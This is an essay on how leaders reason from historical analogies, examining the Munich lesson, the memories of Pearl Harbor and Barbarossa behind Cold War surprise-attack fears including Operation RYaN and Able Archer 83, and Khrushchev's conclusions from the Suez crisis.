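# Historical analogies and formative crises in leaders' political judgment

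## What it means to reason from a past event

Political leaders often judge a new situation by comparing it with an earlier one. Scholars of international relations call this reasoning by historical analogy. The leader sees that the new situation resembles a past event in some respects and infers that it will resemble that event in others. The past event is the source event of the analogy. People usually take a lesson from it, a general rule that they apply to later cases.

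Many leaders reason from past events. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Learning and foreign policy* (1994), lists five who invoked the Munich agreement of 1938 over four decades: Harry Truman in the Korean War, Anthony Eden in the Suez crisis, John Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis, Lyndon Johnson over Vietnam and George Bush in the Gulf War of 1991. Officials also reasoned this way about economic policy when they designed the post-war monetary system at Bretton Woods in 1944, trying to avoid the errors of the Great Depression. Levy judges that such inferences, and the myths that grow up around them, often affect policy far more than ordinary rules of evidence would justify.

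### The Munich agreement and its lesson

In 1938 Adolf Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia where most of the country's German speakers lived. At a conference in Munich on 29 and 30 September, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, and the leaders of France and Italy agreed to the transfer. The Czechoslovak government took no part in the talks. German troops occupied Prague in March 1939. In September they invaded Poland, and Britain and France declared war.

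American leaders of Johnson's generation drew a strategic lesson from this sequence, which the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong sets out in *Beware of Munich* (2021). By giving way, Chamberlain had whetted Hitler's appetite and made a world war inevitable; it would have been better to confront Hitler in 1938, even at the price of war that year. The short version is that concessions encourage aggressors. A leader who applies it to a new case reasons roughly as follows:

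1. In 1938 a dictator demanded a neighbour's territory, and other powers had to choose between a concession and the risk of war.
2. They conceded. The concession encouraged him to take more, and a larger war followed.
3. Another dictator is now making a similar demand, and other powers face a similar choice.
4. A concession will encourage him too, so they should refuse it.

Philosophers describe the general form in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* says that an argument by analogy starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that they share something further. The known similarities support the conclusion to varying degrees but never make it certain. Sometimes no better argument is available. To interpret marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots in Peru, for example, archaeologists looked at present-day Peruvian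 potters, who mark their pots to reclaim them from a shared kiln. A leader with a few days to judge how a foreign government will react is in a similar position.

### Where the inference can go wrong

A leader may have a wrong account of the source event or know too little about it to draw a sound lesson. *Another Munich crisis?* (2025), a commentary in The Strategist, from an Australian think tank, points out that few people who cite Munich know the agreement in detail. A bad account can still lead to a good decision, so a good outcome is poor evidence that the leader had the history right. In *The Guns of August* (1962), the historian Barbara Tuchman argued that Europe's leaders stumbled into the First World War because they had no idea how long and costly it would be and did not know their own armies' plans. Historians have since rejected that argument, according to E-International Relations'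 *History, Learning, and International Relations*. Kennedy admired the book, reportedly kept it in mind during the Cuban missile crisis, and may have been more cautious because of it.

The causal lesson is harder to check than the account of events. Everyone agrees that Chamberlain conceded and that war followed within a year. But the claim that the concession brought on the war depends on what would have happened had he refused, which nobody can observe. Khong calls this claim an unproven assumption. The standard lesson combines two such claims, which need different evidence, and someone could accept either and reject the other. The first, that firmness would have stopped Hitler, depends on his intentions and on how his generals would have behaved. The second, that a war in 1938 would have gone better for Britain and France than the one that began in 1939, depends on the state of the armies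 in each year.

Levy observes that a causal lesson may be universal or may hold only for certain kinds of actor, or in certain places and periods. By the spring of 1939 there was strong evidence that concessions would not satisfy Hitler, but applying that lesson to dictators in general requires evidence from cases other than Munich. Political lessons seldom include such limits. E-International Relations describes the Munich lesson as a bare choice between appeasement and resistance, with no room for a government that combines the two and no mention of when a concession might work.

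Even a sound lesson from the past is misapplied if the new case differs from the old one in a way that matters to the decision. French planners between the wars, for example, correctly concluded that defenders had held a decisive advantage on the Western Front, and they built the Maginot Line. But military technology had changed by the next war, and German armour could go round the fortifications.

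Disputes over historical analogies are usually about whether a difference between the cases matters. In 2025 President Trump proposed that Ukraine give up territory in return for peace with Russia, and his critics cited Munich. The main similarity is that a large autocratic state seizes part of a neighbour and offers assurances about the rest. One difference is that Russia has nuclear weapons and Nazi Germany did not. A critic who draws the analogy has in effect decided that this difference does not affect the answer. The Strategist considers that position defensible, but much harder to defend than the simple statement that Ukraine is another Munich. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May, who taught officials how to use history, assumed that policymakers will draw analogies whatever scholars advise, and so tried to improve how they do it.

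Khong is more pessimistic. He reports that specialists have found analogies generally lead policymakers astray, because policymakers who focus on the similarities overlook the differences. That finding deserves some caution, since scholars are more likely to study a disastrous war than a crisis that ended quietly after a leader drew a sensible comparison.

### First-hand experience and formative events

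The Strategist lists study, tradition, memory and experience as the ways people come to know a past event. It describes personal experience and second-hand memory as by far the most common sources of analogies. Officials rarely have time for study, so Kennedy's use of Tuchman was exceptional.

First-hand experience means having taken part in an event or borne responsibility in it. The Strategist gives the example of Eden, who as prime minister in 1956 compared the Egyptian leader Gamal Abdel Nasser with the dictators of the 1930s. The example needs a small correction, because Eden had resigned as foreign secretary in February 1938, seven months before the Munich conference, and knew at first hand only the diplomacy that led up to the agreement. Still, he had negotiated with Hitler and Mussolini in person, while most people who have cited Munich since have only read or heard about it.

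A formative event lastingly shapes how a person or a generation of leaders sees politics. Munich was formative for Johnson, who in 1938 was a thirty-year-old junior congressman with no part in the negotiations. First-hand experience is neither necessary nor sufficient for an event to be formative. Dan Reiter proposed in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances* (1994) that people tend to draw lessons only from high-impact events, such as large wars and economic depressions, and that these are simple lessons about which policies succeed and which fail. If he is right, leaders take most of their rules from a handful of unusual events and few from the many disputes that governments settled quietly.

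Khong offers some reasons why Munich in particular took such hold in the United States. It fits Americans' picture of their country as a power that acts in time to prevent a greater disaster. It also came to stand for the importance of credibility, since Britain's allies could no longer trust British guarantees afterwards. Because nobody can test what firmness would have achieved in 1938, a leader who uses the analogy can assume that it would have worked.

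Overlearning is giving one event more weight, or applying its lesson more widely, than the evidence warrants. A leader has overlearned Munich if the memory of 1938 leads them to refuse every concession to every autocrat, even on small issues. Levy cites an older case from the historian Jonathan Steinberg. In 1807 the British captured the fleet of neutral Denmark at Copenhagen, and the memory influenced German decisions for a century. Robert Jervis, whose *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) remains the starting point for research on the subject, asked why some events influence leaders so much more than they should.

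Overlearning and misapplication often occur together, but critics should distinguish them because they call for different remedies. A leader can misapply a modest and well-supported lesson by overlooking one fact about the new case, and pointing out that fact may be enough to correct the mistake. It will not be enough for a leader who has overlearned an event, who will find the same pattern in the next case too.

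### Changed beliefs and changed policies

Levy defines learning as a change in beliefs that follows from a person's own experience or from observing events. People often assume that learning also involves an improvement or a change of policy, partly because in everyday speech it means coming to know something true, but Levy's definition requires neither.

Policy can change without anyone having learned anything. A government that leaves a war because its money has run out may believe exactly what it believed at the start, and a new government may reverse a policy it had always opposed. People can also change their minds while the policy stays the same. The person who has learned may lack authority, work in an organisation whose routines are hard to alter, or find it safer to keep quiet. Levy cites Lloyd Etheredge's study of the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of American-backed Cuban exiles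 in April 1961. Etheredge argued that the US government did not learn from the failure partly because subordinates took a personal risk by telling the truth. This is a case of underlearning, which means changing beliefs or policy less than an event warrants.

To show that a past event influenced a government, a researcher has to find a belief that links the event to a later policy, because the order of the two isn't enough evidence. The researcher also has to show that someone with a say in the decision held this belief, and that it was different before the event.

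Some scholars include improvement in the definition of learning. Etheredge, for example, counts a change as learning only if it makes beliefs more accurate or policy more effective. Levy drops this requirement, arguing that the aim is to explain why policies change and that incorrect learning is an important cause of such changes. By Levy's definition, someone who became convinced by the events of 1938 that no dictator can ever be appeased had learned something, whether or not that belief is true.

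The stricter definition is also difficult to apply because the scholar must know what the correct lesson was, and that is often unclear for decades. E-International Relations gives the example of Iraq. A belief in opposing aggressive dictators before they grow strong was among the motives for the American invasion of 2003. President George W. Bush declared success soon after Saddam Hussein fell, but some twenty years later most observers regarded the war as a disaster. Even then, about 48 percent of Americans called the decision to use force wrong and 43 percent called it right. A scholar who judged the lesson in the summer of 2003 might well have reached a different conclusion from one who judged it in 2020.

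Levy's definition has not ended the confusion over the word "learning". He subtitled his article "sweeping a conceptual minefield". Some thirty years later, Bishoy Zaki again called the subject a minefield in *Policy Learning*, because researchers lump many different ideas together as "types of learning".

### Do analogies shape decisions or only justify them?

The central dispute in the field is whether leaders who cite a past event are really reasoning from it. A leader who wants to use force for other reasons, such as an alliance, an election or the interests of the armed forces, can still talk about Munich in a speech, in which case the analogy explains what the leader said but not why they decided to use force.

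There is good reason to suspect that leaders sometimes choose a policy first and find a precedent for it afterwards. E-International Relations describes how political actors cite historical lessons to sell policies they already favour, and occasionally rewrite the history to fit. After the Vietnam War, some American supporters of military intervention produced a new account in which the United States could have won, which served to support a lesson about staying the course. Citing history can also help persuade the public. The Strategist reports a study from early 2025 in which an appeal to a historical analogy moved public opinion towards a foreign policy action by about 7 percent. Leaders may also be able to find a precedent for either side of a decision. The retired American general Matthew Ridgway cited the Korean War as a reason to stay out of Vietnam, while others cited Munich as a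 reason to go in.

By contrast, Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) drew on the American decisions on Vietnam to argue that leaders also use analogies to understand a situation and decide what to do about it. Both positions can be true of the same president, who may reach a decision with the help of an analogy and later use it to persuade Congress. The dispute is over how often an analogy influences the decision itself.

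Private papers are the most obvious place to look for evidence that a leader reasoned from an analogy. While considering whether to intervene massively in Vietnam, Johnson wrote a note to himself: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." He had no audience to persuade, so the note is stronger evidence than the same words in a speech would be. It is still not conclusive, because people rationalise to themselves as well as to others, and much of what historians find in government archives was written by advisers trying to win an argument with their colleagues. An analogy that appears in public speeches but nowhere in the private record is very probably there for show.

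Timing also helps show whether a comparison shaped a decision. If it first appears after the leader has settled on a course, it cannot have caused the choice. An earlier appearance is weaker evidence that it did, because a leader who has talked about Munich for twenty years will have mentioned it before every decision, including those it did not affect.

The options a leader rejected can reveal more about his reasoning than the one he chose. A president might stand firm for many reasons besides Munich. But the Munich lesson rules out even small concessions, since it holds that any concession invites the next demand. Suppose a president dismisses a small compromise as appeasement, without serious discussion, even though the public would accept it. His belief about 1938 then explains something that electoral calculation does not. If he cites Munich in public but offers the compromise in private,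 the lesson is not governing his policy. To apply this test, a historian needs the record of what the leader considered and turned down, which governments tend to keep secret longest.

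## 1941: Pearl Harbor, Barbarossa and the fear of surprise attack

Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, and Japan attacked the United States in December. Neither victim was ready. Both governments spent the Cold War preparing for another surprise attack, but they had different ideas of what it would look like.

### Two attacks and the warnings before them

More than three million German troops invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, in Operation Barbarossa. Joseph Stalin had received plenty of warning. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA monograph by Benjamin Fischer (1997), cites a list of more than 80 indications of the coming attack. But Stalin believed that Hitler would not fight on two fronts and would issue an ultimatum before attacking. German counterintelligence also misled him by passing off the build-up in Poland as preparation for an invasion of Britain. When a spy in Germany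 gave him a week's notice, he wrote obscenities on the report. The Soviet air force lost about 1,200 aircraft on the first day, most of them on the ground. By the end of the year, about three million Soviet soldiers were dead, missing or in German captivity.

On 7 December aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. The attack killed about 2,400 Americans and sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbour, while Japan lost 29 aircraft. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages and knew that war was close. On 27 November the Navy had sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning", which listed the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as likely targets but not Hawaii. The Army commander in Hawaii expected sabotage and parked his aircraft close together so that they were easier to guard, which left them more exposed to bombing.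 On the morning of the attack a radar crew reported a large formation approaching, but the officer on duty assumed it was a flight of American bombers due from California.

Americans remembered Pearl Harbor as an attack without warning. They concluded that a country cannot count on seeing an attack coming, so its forces must be able to survive one. Soviet leaders remembered the German army massing on their border for months while Stalin refused to believe it would invade. They concluded that they should take warning signs seriously and act on them early. Both memories simplify what happened, since the Americans also had warning signs, and German deception made the ones Stalin received harder to read. But they reflect what officials in each country most feared repeating.

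### Pearl Harbor in American policy

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the standard account of the American failure to anticipate the attack. Wohlstetter was a historian at the RAND Corporation, which worked mainly for the US Air Force, and she drew on the 39 volumes of evidence from a congressional inquiry. She called information that pointed to the coming attack "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading material around it "noise". In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. The meaning of that message is clear in hindsight, but at the time Japanese officials were also reporting on ships at Panama, Manila and the American west coast, so an analyst who saw all this traffic had no strong reason to pick out Hawaii.

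Wohlstetter concluded that noise would always hide some signals and that governments should plan on having no warning. The historian David Kahn later objected that none of the intercepts mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. If he is right, American intelligence mostly lacked signals, and the remedy is to collect more of them. Fischer describes the Soviet failure of 1941 as the reverse case, in which the intelligence services collected the necessary information but Stalin misread it.

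Wohlstetter's book came too late to have caused the American policies of the 1950s. Her husband, Albert, led a RAND study that warned in 1954 that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy much of the American bomber force at its overseas bases. That year President Eisenhower asked a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study the danger of surprise attack, and in 1955 it urged better early-warning radar and intelligence. In 1957 the Gaither committee, another group of outside advisers, warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy the bombers on the ground. By 1960 the Strategic Air Command kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes. The memory of Pearl Harbor made such warnings easy to believe, but the range of Soviet bombers and the speed of missiles also gave the advisers good technical grounds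 for them.

Eisenhower also tried to reduce the danger of surprise attack by agreement. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected the proposal, which became known as Open Skies, as espionage. The United States stood to gain more from it because so much about American bases was already public. A year later, American U-2 aircraft began photographing Soviet territory without permission. After the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, Eisenhower told reporters that no one wanted another Pearl Harbor. He was citing 1941 as a reason for his policy, but he was also defending a flight his government had just been caught lying about, so the remark is weaker evidence of Pearl Harbor's influence on him than a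 private remark from 1955 would be.

In November 1958 experts from ten countries met in Geneva to look for ways to prevent surprise attack. The Western delegations wanted a technical discussion of how inspectors could watch missiles, aircraft and other forces. The Soviet side proposed observation posts at railway junctions, ports and main roads, together with troop cuts in central Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. After more than five weeks they had not agreed on an agenda. Each side's proposals fit its memory of 1941 fairly well. Railway junctions, for example, were a good place to watch for preparations for another invasion like Barbarossa. But the proposals also fit each side's interests at the time. The Soviet government wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands and to hide from foreigners how few long-range missiles and bombers it had.

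The Pearl Harbor analogy could support restraint as well as readiness. In October 1962, some of Kennedy's advisers cited the attack in arguing against a surprise air strike on Cuba.

### Operation RYaN

The Soviet memory of 1941 matters most to historians who study the early 1980s. According to Fischer, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, used a computer program in early 1981 to estimate world trends and concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. In May its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a closed meeting of KGB officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence would work together to detect the preparations in an operation called RYaN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack.

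The KGB sent its foreign stations their first instructions that November and much more urgent ones in February 1983, when the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. In the February cable, KGB headquarters calculated that the Soviet Union would have roughly 20 minutes to react after detecting a launch from American territory and working out where the missiles were heading. It put the Pershings' flight time at four to six minutes. Headquarters wanted to detect the decision to attack, because waiting for the launch would leave too little time to react. Fischer infers that the Soviet military planned to destroy the Pershings first if RYaN found convincing signs of an attack. That is plausible, but the cable refers only to retaliation.

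Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), lists some of the signs that KGB officers were to look for: full car parks at government offices, large blood drives, the evacuation of museums, the transfer of money to Swiss banks, the mass slaughter of livestock, and officials suddenly leaving dinners and balls at the same time.

Fischer argues that this way of working came from 1941. Stalin had distrusted secret reports because an enemy could plant them, and he wanted indirect signs that nobody could fake. His head of military intelligence reportedly watched the price of mutton in occupied Europe, reasoning that the Germans would slaughter sheep to make winter coats before invading Russia. Hitler expected to win by autumn and prepared no winter clothing, so watching the price gave no warning. Forty years later the KGB told its London station to watch the price paid to blood donors, although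 British donors were unpaid. Fischer thinks the resemblance suggests that KGB officers were taking ideas from old files.

Fischer also thinks Stalin's successors built a system that assumed the worst because Stalin had mistakenly interpreted the evidence in the most hopeful way. He suggests that the intelligence services had a further motive, because Stalin had blamed them for the disaster, but admits that he cannot prove this. The mutton story is also doubtful. Fischer takes it from Viktor Suvorov, a Soviet defector, and most historians reject Suvorov's claim that Stalin had been about to attack Germany.

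### How a list of signs can confirm a fear

Many of the signs on RYaN's list also occur in peacetime. A finance ministry works late before a budget, and a hospital appeals for blood after an accident. The final version of the list, which the services settled only in 1986, had 292 entries. If each had a 5 per cent chance of occurring in a week when nobody was planning a war, about fifteen would occur each week on average.

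To learn anything from a sign, an analyst needs to know how much more often it appears before an attack than at other times. The rule is:

odds of attack after seeing the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if an attack is coming ÷ chance of the sign if it is not)

If officials work late as often in peacetime as before a war, lit office windows are not evidence that war is coming. The Soviet services had no example of a government preparing a nuclear first strike, so they could not estimate how often officials work late before one. They could have measured the peacetime rate by counting lit windows for a year, but an officer who starts counting during a crisis has no ordinary year for comparison.

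Reporting rules can make the problem worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, recalled that officers had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Another former officer, Yuri Shvets, wrote that material from RYaN went into the daily briefings for the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee. Reports from several capitals would then seem to support one another, although they agreed partly because headquarters had asked every station to look for the same things. Worried leaders would ask for more reports and get them. Miles recounts that American investigators later called this a self-reinforcing cycle.

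A list of this kind also leaves out evidence that no attack is coming. Stalin had explained away every warning because he was sure that Hitler would wait. RYaN's designers guarded against that error, but an officer who looks only for preparations can make the opposite one and expect an attack when none is planned. The officer can even take a quiet week as proof that the enemy is hiding its preparations.

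Some of the people involved saw these weaknesses. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, thought RYaN was a waste of time, though he still built a round-the-clock centre to watch for the signs. Miles doubts that RYaN had become a working warning system by 1983. The KGB ran it from a research institute, as a project on using computers to analyse intelligence, and a month before the NATO exercise that November its head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the basic decisions had not yet been made. This is good evidence that the computer model was unfinished, but the reports may still have had an effect, since stations were already collecting information by hand and an alarming report can reach a leader without passing through a computer.

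### Able Archer 83

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union deteriorated sharply in 1983. In March President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a missile shield, and Andropov, now the Soviet leader, accused him of devising new ways to start and win a nuclear war. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people aboard.

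From 7 to 11 November, NATO headquarters in Europe held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then West Germany, where they used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. The National Security Archive (2013), a Washington research group that publishes declassified records, counted at least four features that earlier versions lacked, although many writers have described the exercise as routine. Planners had also given parts to very senior officials. According to Miles, the White House had these officials withdrawn so that Moscow would not misread the exercise.

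During the Able Archer exercise, Soviet aircraft with nuclear weapons went on alert in East Germany and Poland. Gordievsky later said that on 8 or 9 November KGB headquarters sent its European stations an urgent telegram that reported a nonexistent alert at American bases and suggested it might be the start of a countdown to war. He claimed that the world had come closer to nuclear war than at any time since 1962.

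Accounts of 1983 often conflate two claims that need separate evidence: that Soviet leaders in these years seriously feared an American attack, and that they took this exercise for the start of one.

Fischer accepts that Soviet leaders had a general fear of attack but doubts that the Able Archer exercise alarmed them. He relies on the memoirs of former Soviet officials, East German files and the RYaN cables that Gordievsky smuggled out. In 1993 Sergei Tarasenko, who had worked in the Soviet foreign ministry, described a top-secret KGB paper of late 1983 that reported American readiness for a first strike. But the November telegram is missing from Gordievsky's published cables, and senior Soviet officials told an American researcher they had never heard of Able Archer. Fischer thinks the exercise made more of an impression in the White House than in the Kremlin. In a remark published by the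 National Security Archive, Reagan wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us", and he wanted to discuss this with Soviet leaders face to face.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, went further in 1990. It took up the case because of Leonard Perroots, the Air Force general who headed intelligence for US air forces in Europe during the exercise. He had seen the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. In his *End of Tour Report Addendum*, Perroots (1989) called it "a potentially disastrous situation". The board reread American intelligence records and interviewed American and British officials. It found that American actions might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", a finding the National Security Archive (2015) highlighted when the report was released 25 years later. The board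 wrote that Soviet commanders might have been seriously concerned that the exercise was cover for an attack, but that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. It also disputed American intelligence agencies' 1984 conclusion that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war.

Miles rejects both the board's reading and much of Fischer's. He points out that nearly every dramatic account comes from Gordievsky or Western officials, and turns to East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records. Warsaw Pact intelligence services knew the exercise's script in advance and called it a rehearsal. East Germany had a spy inside NATO headquarters who reported no preparations for war. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. The Soviet alert also ended on 9 November, the day the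 exercise moved to nuclear weapons, which is hard to explain if commanders feared that phase was real.

His other evidence is less decisive. The East German defence minister's calm briefing took place in September, so it cannot show how anyone reacted in November. Many of the Soviet officials who denied that there had been a scare spoke years later and had reason to appear level-headed. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and Miles calls the files of its allies an imperfect substitute.

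Both sides draw on the same witnesses. Fischer cites Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, as saying that Andropov was the first Soviet leader since Stalin who seemed to believe in a surprise American attack, but Miles cites Dobrynin's memoirs for the view that Soviet policymakers never expected anything like Pearl Harbor. Tarasenko described the KGB paper at a conference, and a page or two later in the published record another former official, Anatoly Chernyaev, ruled out any real fear of a nuclear attack.

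In 2021 the State Department published Perroots's letter, along with intelligence on the Soviet alert. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) identifies the most important new item as an intercepted order to the Soviet 4th Air Army, whose alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". A month later, Miles (2021) maintained his position in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*. In 2024 an appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original letter, and the State Department then removed 15 pages on the exercise from its published history. The Archive republished the pages in *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* and argued that the Soviet military leadership had genuinely feared a first strike.

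The 4th Air Army's alert counts against the view that Soviet forces were merely following routine. It is weaker evidence of what their leaders believed, because an air force may load weapons as a precaution or to send a message. Miles notes that the national holiday on 7 November gave Soviet missile crews another reason to be on guard. Perroots had suggested moving the exercise away from that date because the overlap made warning signs impossible to interpret.

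The danger depended only partly on what Andropov believed. If Perroots had recommended an American alert, Soviet officers would have had real preparations to report, and the Soviet response would have alarmed NATO in turn.

### Would the Soviet leaders have been afraid without 1941?

Some leading officials did appeal to 1941. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who became chief of the Soviet General Staff in 1984, told Dobrynin that Soviet military doctrine came down to "1941 shall not be repeated". In 1991 the deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence warned the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, of an American plot and reminded him that Stalin had dismissed warnings of the German attack. But neither man was speaking specifically about the decision of 1981. Akhromeyev was describing doctrine in general, and the KGB official was trying to win an argument a decade later.

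Fischer and Miles both link RYaN to 1941, but neither quotes a Soviet leader who gave the German invasion as the reason for starting RYaN. Fischer reprints two passages of the February 1983 cable. One orders a continual watch for signs of a decision to attack, and the other explains how little time the Soviet Union would have to react. Neither passage mentions 1941. When Andropov told Wolf in 1980 that he feared nuclear war, he cited statements by American officials and their search for nuclear superiority. In July 1981, two months after his speech to the KGB, he told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one.

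New weapons alone could have caused considerable alarm. Britain had never suffered an attack like Barbarossa, yet in the 1960s it kept nuclear bombers ready to take off within minutes because it would have had only about four minutes' warning of Soviet missiles. Soviet leaders had other grounds for concern. In 1981 a fleet of 83 American and allied ships sailed into northern waters undetected, and in 1983 American naval aircraft staged a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island. The timing also supports this explanation. Stalin's successors had all lived through 1941, but Dobrynin says that until the 1980s they trusted American political institutions to prevent an unprovoked attack. They had remembered 1941 for forty years, so that memory cannot explain why some of them changed their minds around 1981.

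The memory of 1941 may explain why Soviet leaders reacted as they did. The Pershings gave them good reason to protect their command posts and watch the missile sites, but little reason to study blood banks and cattle. Fischer also notes that leaders who had lived through the invasion took the threat more seriously than younger KGB officers such as Gordievsky and Shvets, who knew the invasion only as history. This is some evidence that the memory mattered, but the two groups also had different jobs. The leaders were responsible for the country's survival, while their subordinates had to do the tedious work of counting lit windows. Some people who had experienced the war first-hand were also sceptical, including Wolf, who was a student in Moscow when the Germans invaded. Andropov and the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, were more alarmed than other Politburo members, most of whom were of the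 same generation.

The new weapons also made the comparison with 1941 seem more apt. One reason to think the analogy was misapplied is that Hitler could hope to destroy the Red Army in one campaign, whereas an American president in 1983 would have faced retaliation from thousands of nuclear warheads. But Miles finds that Warsaw Pact leaders feared this difference was disappearing. They thought accurate new American missiles could destroy most of the Soviet arsenal and Reagan's shield might stop the rest.

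Short warning times and vulnerable missiles would therefore probably have frightened Soviet leaders even without the memory of Barbarossa. The memory more likely affected how readily they assumed the worst and what they told their spies to look for. Papers on the decision of spring 1981 are the most likely to settle the matter, because Andropov and his colleagues would have had to explain to one another why they thought an attack was possible.

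## 1956 to 1962: What Khrushchev concluded from the Suez crisis

On 5 November 1956, while British and French troops were fighting in Egypt, the Soviet government asked the British prime minister how Britain would fare if attacked with rockets. Britain agreed to a ceasefire the next day. Nikita Khrushchev believed that his threat had ended the war. Most historians credit American pressure instead, and several think this mistaken belief led to his later threats over Berlin and his decision to send missiles to Cuba.

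### Eden and the dictators of the 1930s

The crisis began on 26 July 1956, when Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. British and French shareholders owned most of the company, and much of western Europe's oil came through the canal. Anthony Eden already regarded Nasser as an enemy. *The Role of Ambiguity in Strategic Deterrence* (Blum, 1976), a master's thesis, dates this view to 1 March, when the king of Jordan dismissed the British general who led his army and Eden blamed Nasser.

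Eden interpreted the seizure of the canal by analogy with the 1930s. On 5 August he wrote to President Eisenhower that he had never thought Nasser a Hitler, because Nasser had no warlike people behind him, but that the parallel with Mussolini was close. But a month later he compared the seizure with Hitler's early moves, beginning with the occupation of the Rhineland in 1936. The Mussolini comparison came from his own career, as he had resigned in 1938 over Chamberlain's wish to open talks with Italy. According to Blum, the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, and his Israeli counterpart, David Ben-Gurion, both saw Nasser as a Hitler.

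These governments also had other reasons to want Nasser gone. Mollet hoped that an Israeli attack on Egypt would weaken the rebellion in French Algeria, and Eden feared for Britain's oil and its standing in the Middle East. The comparison with the 1930s did not always lead to support for war. Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the Labour opposition, told the House of Commons on 2 August that Nasser was behaving exactly as Mussolini and Hitler had. But he wanted Britain to act through the United Nations, and he later opposed the invasion.

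Eden's attitude to compromise is better evidence that the 1930s guided him. Blum reports that Eden saw anything short of a military response as the start of another era of appeasement. In October Egypt was unexpectedly conciliatory at the United Nations and accepted an Anglo-French draft resolution, so Britain and France added a section that Egypt was certain to refuse. Either a belief in the lesson of Munich or simply a decision to overthrow Nasser would explain this.

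### The invasion and the Soviet notes

British, French and Israeli officials agreed on a secret plan at Sèvres, near Paris, on 24 October. Israel attacked through the Sinai desert on 29 October. Britain and France then demanded that both sides withdraw ten miles from the canal and that Egypt accept a temporary occupation of the canal zone. When Egypt refused, as the planners had intended, British and French aircraft began bombing its airfields. On 2 November the UN General Assembly adopted an American proposal calling for a ceasefire. British and French paratroops landed at Port Said, at the northern end of the canal, on the morning of 5 November.

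Khrushchev was preoccupied with Hungary, where Soviet troops moved to crush an uprising on 4 November. That day the Presidium (as the Politburo was then called) also discussed how to help Egypt more actively, but its ideas were modest. The Wilson Center's *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium* (1956) mention wider newspaper coverage and perhaps a demonstration at the British embassy.

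The notes that went out a day later were much more aggressive. Khrushchev dictated them and the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, signed them, according to Maloney's study of nuclear forces in the crisis, *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back* (2026). Their texts appear in Keesing's Record of World Events' *Marshal Bulganin's Messages to President Eisenhower, Sir Anthony Eden, M. Mollet* (1956). Bulganin proposed to Eisenhower that American and Soviet forces stop the fighting together, which the White House called "unthinkable". He told Eden that some countries could attack Britain with "rocket techniques" instead of a navy or an air force, and that the Soviet government was determined to crush the aggressors by force, but he did not say outright that it would fire rockets at Britain. He was vaguer with Mollet, asking only how France would fare against "modern and terrible means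 of destruction".

The Soviet Union was bluffing about rockets, because it could not have hit Britain or France with them from its own territory. It had first tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in February 1956, and the CIA estimated its missiles' range at 800 nautical miles, enough to reach either country only from bases in eastern Europe. But it could have used bombers for a nuclear attack. Maloney counts about 300 Tu-16 jet bombers and says that one division of them in Ukraine was already on alert with nuclear weapons, which American intelligence did not know. The best reason to doubt that the Soviet Union would launch such an attack was the much larger American arsenal.

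Eisenhower doubted that the threat was serious but did not dismiss it. He told advisers that the Soviet leaders were frightened and furious, and that nothing was more dangerous than a dictatorship in that state of mind. He was thinking of Hitler's last days. He approved most of the precautions his military chiefs proposed, but refused to send the Strategic Air Command's tankers to their forward bases.

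### Why Britain stopped

Moscow radio broadcast the notes at about ten in the evening of 5 November, London time. The main British and French force still landed from the sea the next morning. At 9.45 that morning Eden, who was ill and under pressure from his cabinet, decided to stop the operation. The ceasefire took effect at midnight.

The most powerful pressure came from Washington. Britain was using up its gold and dollar reserves to support the pound, and the United States would not back a loan from the International Monetary Fund while the fighting continued. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, had been one of the invasion's strongest supporters, but on 6 November he argued for a ceasefire. He warned colleagues that Britain had lost about £100 million in a week, though the true figure was nearer £30 million.

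Eden was also running out of reasons to continue. He had told Parliament that Britain was intervening to separate Israel and Egypt, but the Israelis had taken their last objective on 5 November and the United Nations was assembling a peacekeeping force. He wrote in his reply to Bulganin that Britain had virtually achieved its aim.

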